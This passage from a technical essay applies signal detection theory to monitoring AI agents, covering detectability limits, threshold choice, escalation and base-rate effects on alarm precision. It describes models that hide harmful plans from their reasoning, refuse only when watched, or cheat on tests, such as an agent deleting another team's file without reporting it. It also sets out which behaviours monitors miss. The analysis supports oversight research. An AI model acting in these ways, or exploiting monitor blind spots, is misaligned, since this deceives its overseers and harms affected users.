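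### Three meanings of "undetectable"

The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Here the two distributions are the evidence that bad actions leave and the evidence that good actions leave. Every overseer, however clever, in effect picks a set of possible evidence to flag. Its hit rate is the probability of that set for bad actions and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same set for good ones, so

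H − F ≤ TV

TV is therefore the highest value of J that any overseer can reach with that evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an equivalent bound for programs that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. At any threshold, a program's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that a detector's AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, and constructs a case that reaches this limit. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595.

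For normal distributions with equal spreads, TV = 2Φ(d'/2) − 1, which is 0.68 when d' is 2. If a share u of bad actions leaves no trace, TV is at most 1 − u. In the example where 30% leave no trace, TV is 0.61.

Behaviour is *undetectable in principle* if TV is zero, or too small to matter, for all the evidence that anyone could collect. Skill and computing power can't help then. This is a strong claim, and testing one kind of evidence can't establish it. Swets reports a study in which radiologists looked for brain lesions in 136 patients, each of whom had both a CT scan and a radionuclide scan. The AUROC was 0.97 with CT and 0.87 with radionuclide scans, so the same lesions were much easier to find with CT. The amount of evidence also matters. Some researchers had taken the AUROC limit to mean that AI-written text can't be detected when TV is small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated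 Text Detection* argues in response that a collection of sentences can have a large TV even if single sentences do not.

Behaviour is *undetectable to a particular overseer* if the evidence differs but the overseer's scores do not. The bound also applies to the scores, whose TV can't exceed that of the evidence and may be far smaller if the overseer reads the evidence badly.

Behaviour is *undetectable at an acceptable false-alarm rate* if the overseer can tell it apart from good behaviour to some extent, but not at any threshold its users could accept. An overseer with a d' of 1 has a TV of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.76, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches only 2% of bad actions. The TV bound doesn't show this, because at that false-alarm rate it only limits the hit rate to 38%. More reviewers could help, because they would make a higher false-alarm rate acceptable.

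### Unwritten reasoning, expert flaws and hidden motives

Suppose a model plans to steal data and writes none of the plan in its chain of thought. For a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, TV may be close to zero, though perhaps not exactly zero, because an odd gap in the reasoning is evidence too. The commands that copy the data are still in the log, and the model's internal activations may also differ. Even if that monitor can't detect the plan, others might. Experiments are needed to measure how much monitors gain from reading a model's reasoning.

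A flaw that only an expert would see is a different problem. Say a model writes an encryption routine with a subtle error in it. The reviewer has the complete code, and no piece of code is both flawed and sound, so TV is 1 and a perfect reviewer would make no mistakes. A reviewer who knows no cryptography may still have a d' of zero. Telling this reviewer to be stricter would only make them reject more sound code along with the flawed code. Training, a specialist or a good testing tool might help.

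The hardest of these cases arises when two models take the same action from different motives. One refuses to help with a cyberattack because it is averse to causing harm, and the other refuses because it expects someone to be watching. If their transcripts are the same, TV is zero for anyone who reads them. A monitor that judges single actions has missed nothing, because the refusal was acceptable either way. But an auditor has to judge the whole model, and the second model might help with the attack if it believed nobody was watching. The auditor needs evidence from inside the model or from situations in which the motives lead to different actions. If no such situation is possible, nobody can detect the difference from behaviour, but it is also hard to see what harm it could do.

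### The case for keeping the yes-or-no split

The best argument for a yes-or-no split is that an average can hide one. One monitor with a hit rate of 70% might catch 70% of every kind of bad action, while another might catch every instance of seven equally common kinds and none of three others. The first monitor will probably soon catch a model that keeps misbehaving, but a model that keeps to the three missed kinds can evade the second indefinitely. Telling a developer which three kinds the monitor can't detect therefore adds important information to the 70% figure. The letter-search experiment suggests that detection is sometimes all-or-none, so the second monitor is plausible.

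This is a good argument against relying on one average, but it does not justify dividing behaviour into detectable and undetectable kinds. The mixture model can already represent the second monitor, with u equal to 0 for seven kinds of behaviour and 1 for three. Calling the readable kinds "detectable" also leaves out how often the monitor catches them. And "undetectable" is incomplete until someone specifies the evidence, the overseer and the false-alarm rate, because changing any of these can make undetectable behaviour detectable.

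A developer could instead publish a hit rate for each kind of behaviour, next to the false-alarm rate. If the monitor can't detect a kind, its hit rate for that kind would be no higher than the monitor's false-alarm rate. Estimating these hit rates well takes a reasonable number of test cases of each kind, and for rare behaviour there may be only four or five. With so few, the data may support only a rough yes or no on whether the monitor detects that kind.

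## Choosing the threshold

An ROC curve shows which pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate an overseer can reach, but not which pair to choose. The best choice depends on how common bad cases are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Anyone who knows these can calculate the threshold with the least expected harm. Developers seldom know them well, so many instead limit the false-alarm rate or send doubtful cases to a person.

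### The cost-minimising rule

Let p be the probability that a case is bad, given the evidence in front of the overseer. Passing the case is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost of passing it is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. The expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

p/(1 − p) > C_FA/C_miss

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio, where π is the base rate. The likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of this evidence if the case is bad, divided by its probability if the case is good. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

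flag when LR > [(1 − π)/π] × [C_FA/C_miss]

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, assign pay-offs to all four outcomes and find that only two differences matter: hit versus miss, and correct pass versus false alarm. C_miss should therefore include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. A monitor that reads transcripts a day later can't stop a deletion, so the deletion doesn't count towards its C_miss, though any later damage does.

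For normal distributions with equal spreads, the likelihood ratio at a distance c above the midpoint is e^(d'c). If K is the right-hand side of the rule, the best criterion is

c = ln(K)/d'

Take an overseer with a d' of 2 and a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

| Base rate | K | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
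| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

In the first row, the rarity of bad cases exactly offsets the greater harm of missing one, so the best threshold is midway between the distributions. In the last row, the best threshold misses 90% of bad cases, and the overseer is hardly worth having. A million cases at that base rate include ten bad ones. Without an overseer, all ten would be missed, which would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms. The best threshold reduces the total harm to the equivalent of about 9,500 false alarms. A threshold at the midpoint would raise it to 160,000, nearly all of it from false alarms. An overseer with a d' of 3 could reduce it to 6,300 and catch 49% of the bad cases.

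Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal. Maximising accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the overseer in the table would catch 0.7% of bad cases. Maximising Youden's index puts the threshold at the midpoint whatever the base rate. That is right for the first row of the table but badly wrong for the last.

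### When nobody agrees on the cost of a miss

The rule works best for frequent mistakes with modest costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of a human review by multiplying the reviewer's time by their hourly wage. Nobody can calculate the cost of the theft of a model's weights that way, and reasonable people's estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand.

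In the last row of the table, someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would choose a threshold with a hit rate of 0.7%, while someone who thinks it is 100,000 times as bad would choose one with a hit rate of 84%. They would still disagree if the overseer were better, choosing hit rates of 21% and 93% at a d' of 3. Misjudging the base rate can shift the threshold just as far, because a tenfold lower base rate raises K by about as much as a tenfold lower cost of a miss.

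Setting C_miss to infinity doesn't help, because K is then zero and the overseer should flag everything. Qian (2026) shows in *Removable Defects* that any fixed miss rate becomes ruinous as the loss from each miss grows. The miss rate must then fall in proportion to the loss, or something else must cap the loss, such as a spending limit on an agent. A cap also limits C_miss, which narrows the disagreement about its value.

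It is often easier to start with a threshold and work out how many times worse than a false alarm it implies a miss to be. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give an example from mammography. Following up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5% catches 80% of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 2% raises these rates to 95% and 50%. By the cost rule, the first cut-off implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, and the second implies 49 times. People who can't come up with a ratio themselves may still be able to judge that a ratio of 19 is too low.

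The same calculation works for Claude Code's auto mode. Its second stage lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If 1% of checked actions are bad, adding the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 77 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is bad, the limit is about 7,800. A false alarm usually leads to one retry. Deleting a branch seems more than 77 times as bad as that, but it may be about 7,800 times as bad, or less. According to Anthropic, a 17% miss rate is a big improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who read every command carefully.

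But C_FA is not constant here, because auto mode stops and asks the user after twenty refusals in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, harmless work alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Using only the first stage would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

### A fixed false-alarm budget

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a version of the problem without assigning costs to errors. Their method sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then maximizes the hit rate within that limit. They proved that the best test again flags cases above some likelihood ratio, so this method and the cost rule choose points on the same ROC curve. Gao describes both methods for monitors of AI agents and uses the false-alarm limit, because the experiments did not measure the costs of unnecessary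 reviews and blocked actions.

A false-alarm budget suits a team with limited reviewer time. If reviewers can handle 1,000 alarms per million actions and nearly all actions are good, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1%. The team doesn't need to know the exact base rate, and it can set the threshold using only good cases, which are plentiful. The team also has to decide whether the budget applies to each step or to a whole sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, which makes the same percentage much stricter than if it applied to each step.

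A false-alarm budget ignores the stakes. With a d' of 2, a 1% budget gives a hit rate of 37% at every base rate. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, this budget leads to about twice as much harm as the best threshold when one case in 1,000 is bad. When one in 100,000 is bad, the harm equals 16,300 false alarms per million cases, more than the 10,000 there would be with no overseer.

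A developer also needs enough good cases to show that a threshold meets its false-alarm budget. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent good cases. The true false-alarm rate will be above 5% if all m scores fall within the lowest 95% of good scores, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability drops below 5% at m = 59, so Gao requires at least 59 good cases for a 5% budget at 95% confidence. By the same formula, a 0.1% budget needs about 3,000. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent good cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly refuses to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

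A monitor can stay within its budget and still catch nothing. In another of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 bad cases at the threshold for a 5% budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns when an agent is about to fail. In 25 of 48 runs with a nominal 10% budget, the system never raised an alert. It sorted agents' progress into a few risk levels, and successful agents reached the highest level so often that alerting there would have exceeded the budget. The system could have raised some alerts within the budget if it had used finer scores or alerted on only a random share of the cases at the highest level.

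### Sending doubtful cases to someone else

Chow's rule, published in 1970, adds a third option, declining to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, a classifier should answer only when one of the two classes has a probability above 80%.

When misses and false alarms have unequal costs, an overseer that can escalate cases for review needs two cut-offs. If a review costs C_R and always gives the right answer, the overseer should pass a case when p is below C_R/C_miss, block it when p is above 1 − C_R/C_FA, and escalate it otherwise. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a wrongly blocked action 10 and a review 1. The overseer should then pass cases with p below 0.1%, block those with p above 90% and escalate the rest. Without reviewers, it should block every case with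 p above about 1%. Swets and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, with two or three thresholds for increasingly serious responses.

This depends heavily on the reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers in the example did no better, escalation would have the lowest expected loss only for cases with a probability between about 0.7% and 1.0%, even if they never rejected good work. The form of the question may matter too. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous, but people probably read plans more carefully than individual requests.

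Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, at least near the cut-offs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. It describes an alternative that picks two points on the ROC curve to minimise total cost, but this still requires knowing the error costs, which are usually unknown.

Language models differ widely in when they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then decide whether to act on them or escalate to a person. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. Under Chow's rule, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (loss from escalating/loss from an error). If an error causes four times as much loss as escalating,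 the threshold is 75%.

The models' thresholds, meaning the accuracy at which they escalated half the time, ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line had the model escalating most cases even at perfect accuracy. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, as if it were eleven times as bad. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that the true ratio was four raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason at length, the share rose to 79%.

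### How longer accounts of the work move the threshold

A threshold can move without anyone deciding to move it. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the cause was how much an assistant wrote about its own checking. For each of 19 requests, the researchers combined a correct and a flawed recommendation with four levels of account:

- no account;
- a four-step summary;
- a walkthrough of every criterion;
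- a walkthrough that also claimed to have re-examined one particular criterion, which on flawed recommendations was the broken one.

The customer reviews supplied as evidence either carried a label naming the restaurant they described or did not. Each of the five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. Without labels, the pooled results were:

| Account of the checking | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
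|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra claim | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models were less accurate with longer accounts, and Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to a shift in the criterion rather than to a poorer ability to spot flaws. This is probably right, but the d' column is weaker evidence than it seems. With a walkthrough, the models caught all of roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the d' in the table is a corrected value that depends on the number of judgments. Ten times as many judgments without a miss would have given a d' of about 3.3 instead of 2.66. A large fall in discriminability is unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a rise.

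The models differed a great deal. The table shows each one's false-alarm rate with no account and with the most elaborate one.

| Model | Reviews without labels | Reviews with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance. Labels helped every model, cutting the pooled odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Without labels, about 60% of false alarms cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described, and with labels none did. But false alarms still rose with longer accounts in the three non-Anthropic models. About half of the remaining false alarms occurred because the model counted it as a fault when no review confirmed a criterion. Length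 alone doesn't explain the effect, since Qwen rejected slightly more correct work after the plain walkthrough (98%) than after the longest account (96%).

Escalating low-confidence verdicts would not have fixed Qwen's false alarms. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected correct work, so a confidence cut-off might have caught some of its false alarms.

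Chen and colleagues also calculate when the stricter threshold would be worth using. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a walkthrough prevents seven misses and causes 105 extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of recommendations were flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful. The estimate of 15 rests on a miss rate of 1.4%, based on about four misses, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

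The experiment can't show whether a confident account would hide a subtler error, because the evidence of each flaw was on the page. The tasks also came from a single domain, and the two models that stayed steady share a developer, so it isn't clear what made them steady.

### Better overseers and better thresholds

Chen and colleagues recommend a more capable model when discriminability is weak and recalibration when the threshold is misplaced. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined seem to come from weak discriminability. In those cases, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A stricter threshold would also block commands that users had approved. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the changes did more harm than good.

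Comparing overseers at their default settings can hide whether an overseer discriminates poorly or has a badly placed threshold. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that an AI judge can have higher reported sensitivity than its rival at its default threshold and still be worse along the whole curve. The paper recommends asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying one's own cut-off, which works even when the judge's internal scores are inaccessible. The mix of test cases can also mislead. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings from images, notes that when many buildings in a test are unsafe, answering "unsafe" more readily can raise accuracy even if discrimination gets worse.

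*Sensitivity or Criterion* measures sensitivity and criterion separately in models that decide whether to act. Values of the criterion c from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because each depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. The paper therefore introduces a diagnostic called FlipAct, whose questions share a common scale. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer to normal it would bring the room, and the correct answer is "yes" when the score is above zero. The researchers fit a curve to how often a model answers "yes" at each score. The curve's slope measures the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's criterion.

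The researchers tested 44 open models. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so one was much too reluctant to act and the other too ready. Of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion, 18 were too reluctant. Reversing the question showed that for some this was mostly a preference for the word "no". The exact criteria are somewhat uncertain for nine of the 21 models, because their share of yes answers never reached 50% and the point where it would do so is an extrapolation.

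*Sensitivity or Criterion* also reports attempts to change sensitivity and criterion separately. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, raised one Mistral model's tool use from 37% to 55% of requests but lowered its accuracy by three points. The researchers then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. All four became readier to act without a significant change in sensitivity, and their accuracy on new FlipAct questions rose by one to five points. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell where it had been too ready.

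Recalibrating a model requires first knowing whether it acts too often or too rarely. Steering five models towards action on five benchmarks lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs. When the researchers used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering, it lowered accuracy in only one pair.

Training the four models on correct answers had a much larger effect on FlipAct itself, raising accuracy by 17 to 24 points and improving both sensitivity and criterion. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks, but the shift in criterion from imitating steered copies did.

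## Base rates and what an alarm means

In the example of Claude Code's auto mode, where 1% of actions are bad, 83 of the 123 alarms are correct, so the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 67%. If only 0.1% of actions were bad, the classifier would have a precision of 17% with the same error rates. Precision therefore depends on how often the watched system takes bad actions as well as on the monitor.

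### Precision and the odds form of Bayes' rule

Out of N cases, πN are bad, where π is the base rate. The overseer flags HπN of these, and it also flags F(1 − π)N of the good ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

This is Bayes' rule applied to an alarm. The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of bad cases for each good one. Before an alarm the odds are π/(1 − π). Among flagged cases they are πH to (1 − π)F, so

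odds after an alarm = odds before × H/F

An alarm from a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 45. If one case in 1,000 is bad, an alarm raises those odds from 1:999 to 45:999, or about 1:22, so precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, is 4.3%. A perfect hit rate would raise the multiplier only to 50, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 90.

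Precision is an average over strong and weak alarms. If the scores for good and bad cases have equal spreads, this monitor has a d' of 3.3, and the likelihood ratio for a case exactly at its threshold is only 3.6. At a base rate of 0.8%, such a case has a 3% chance of being bad, although 27% of all alarms are correct. Reviewers should therefore see the score as well as the alarm.

### One monitor on six models

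The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the cheats. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

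The table applies the monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate to 1,000 runs of six models. The cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
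| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 | 20 | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 37 | 19 | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 167 | 16 | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 458 | 10 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 565 | 7 | 99% |

Gray Swan's researchers wrote these scenarios as tests, so cheating may be much rarer in ordinary use, and worse behaviour is probably rarer still. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. The table's figures are also based on the assumption that the monitor's error rates are the same for every model, which is probably not quite true.

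Suppose a developer replaces a model that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash with one that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, and keeps the same monitor. Nearly all alarms used to be right, but now almost three in four are wrong because cheating is rarer. The change is still an improvement, since alarms fall from 573 to 27 per 1,000 runs and missed cheats fall from 63 to about one. But reviewers who judge the monitor by how often its alarms are right will think it has got worse, and may start dismissing its alarms.

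The reviewers' workload also stops shrinking, because a model that never cheated would still set off 20 alarms per 1,000 runs. Most of their remaining work therefore comes from false alarms. The threshold that minimises expected loss rises as bad cases get rarer, so the developer may be right to make the monitor stricter about what it flags, but falling precision alone is no reason to replace it.

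### Screening for spies and intruders

The US Department of Energy faced the same problem when it used polygraphs to screen employees at its laboratories for spying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Precision |
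|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| High, to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but clears eight of the ten spies. An AUROC of 0.90 was also generous, since the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and expected real screening to be less accurate than tests about a specific incident.

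The council considered both rows of the table unacceptable. It noted that when doctors screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, they usually have a more accurate second test for the people who test positive, and that no such test existed for spies. It advised that a failed polygraph should at most lead to a detailed investigation. It also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other security measures. AI developers are often better placed, because they can follow up an alarm by reading the full log or rerunning the task.

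The Department of Energy later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false alarms in proportion, but precision improves only if spies are more common among those still tested, as they might be in the most sensitive jobs.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes a similar argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small site with a few dozen machines, one security officer and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software flags every intrusive record, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. Lowering the hit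 rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with a perfect hit rate, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms any more.

The evidence for that last step, which concerns how people respond to alarms, was indirect. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, most of whom would apparently have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, the monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would need a base rate above 2.2%. Its alarms would be credible for Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests but not for GPT-6.2 Astra.

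Axelsson also calculated the probability that an unflagged record is harmless. When intrusions are this rare, that probability is close to 1 whatever the hit rate, because nearly every record is harmless to begin with. The odds of an intrusion after no alarm are the odds before, multiplied by (1 − H)/(1 − F). A monitor with a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% reduces the odds by only 8%, yet at Axelsson's base rate more than 99.998% of the records it leaves unflagged are harmless.

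### Alarms per day and reviewers' hours

A monitor that checks N cases a day raises N × [πH + (1 − π)F] alarms, where π is the fraction of cases that are bad, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The number of alarms reviewers can handle is their total working time divided by the time each review takes. When bad cases are rare, false alarms take up nearly all of the reviewers' time.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gives figures that can be converted into hours of review. Its detectors check the records of finished sessions for agents that followed instructions an attacker had hidden in something they read. The table shows two of the detectors on 1,000 simulated sessions, 20 of them hijacked. The hours assume ten minutes per review.

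| Detector | AUROC | Hijacks caught | Alarms | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 15 | 203 | 8% | 34 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.936 | 14 | 58 | 24% | 10 |

The logistic regression catches one or two more hijacks than the neural network, but its alarms take 24 more hours to review. A team with only ten hours could review about 60 of the logistic regression's 203 alarms. If the team picked them at random, it would find four or five hijacks, compared with 14 if it used the neural network. A hijack is still missed if nobody has time to read its alarm, so a high false-alarm rate can lower the overall hit rate. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first would recover some of the loss.

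About half the sessions in the researchers' own test set were hijacked, and in that mix the logistic regression has a precision of 80%. In eleven published evaluations of such detectors that they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A security team that based its expected precision on a test like these would plan for far too few reviewers.

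Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are more difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 12% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% if they were all hard negatives. So even someone who knows the base rate exactly can be wrong about precision by a factor of three.

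Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built monitors to detect agents that secretly pursue their own goals. They expect such behavior to be rare and warn that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who check its alarms, so they compared monitors on the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%. That range is still very generous, because a monitor at its upper end would raise nearly 200 false alarms per 1,000 sessions, about as many as the logistic regression.

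### Whether overseers miss more when targets are rare

So far the error rates have stayed the same while the base rate changed, but human error rates change with the base rate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with mammograms, airport baggage and road hazards.

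Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by a large 1.8 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, with no reliable change in discriminability. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from the smallest studies and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Expertise made no reliable difference. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, though targets are that rare in many real searches.

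Raising the threshold when targets become rare is partly sensible. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, a searcher who only wants to be right as often as possible should raise it by ln(99)/d', or about 1.5 if d' is 3. The rise in misses in the original experiment implies a shift of about 0.95, assuming discriminability stayed the same and the spreads were equal. The searchers may therefore have raised their threshold by less than they would have if they cared only about accuracy. But a higher threshold is harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with cancers and weapons.

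The effect is stronger when people learn after every case whether they were right, presumably because they keep hearing that there was nothing to find. In some experiments without feedback, people who sorted items one at a time did the reverse and began to count milder cases as targets once clear ones became rare. Reviewers of AI transcripts seldom learn whether they were right, and their work is perhaps closer to sorting than to searching, so it's hard to predict which way their thresholds would move.

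For someone who reviews alarms, the relevant prevalence is the monitor's precision. A reviewer of GPT-6.2 Astra's alarms in the example would find a real problem in about one case in four, which is not especially rare. If only one alarm in 2,200 were real, the reviewer could work for weeks without finding one. One possible remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to plant known targets and tell people afterwards whether they caught them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced the effect in letter searches, but mainly for the planted kind of target. If a developer planted transcripts in which files were deleted, reviewers might mainly get better at noticing deleted files.

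No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model monitors show the low-prevalence effect. A monitor that reads each transcript in a fresh session has no information from earlier ones about how rare bad cases are. A monitor could show the effect if it judged many transcripts in one session, or if its instructions included a base rate.

The closest evidence comes from Laubrock, who tested how six open models used stated base rates when judging whether German texts were written by AI. Under Bayes' rule, if the stated odds fall tenfold, the odds in the model's answer should fall tenfold too. The models adjusted too little before the training that turns them into assistants, and most adjusted too much after it. If monitors behave the same way, telling one that sabotage is extremely rare could make it more reluctant to raise an alarm than the base rate justifies. That is one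 more reason to ask for a graded verdict and apply a separate cut-off.

### When nobody knows the base rate

These formulas need a base rate, and nobody has one for rare, hidden misbehaviour. Even estimates of ordinary cheating vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Its own audit found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The groups of runs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but using them as base rates would give the monitor in the example a precision of 12%, 61% or 96%.

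Uncertainty about the base rate sometimes matters very little. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Across that range, precision only rises from 82% to 88%. If all anyone can say about sabotage is that its base rate lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, precision is between one in 22,000 and 4%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it most alarms are false, so the developer already knows to make the first check of each one quick.

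Reviewers can also measure precision without knowing the base rate, by checking the alarms. Suppose a monitor raises 2,000 alarms in a million sessions and careful reviewers confirm 100 of them. Precision is 5%, and at least one session in 10,000 was bad. Setting an upper limit on the number of bad sessions requires an assumption about the hit rate. If the monitor catches at least half of them, there were at most 200, or one in 5,000. If it might catch only 1%, there could have been 10,000, or one in 100.

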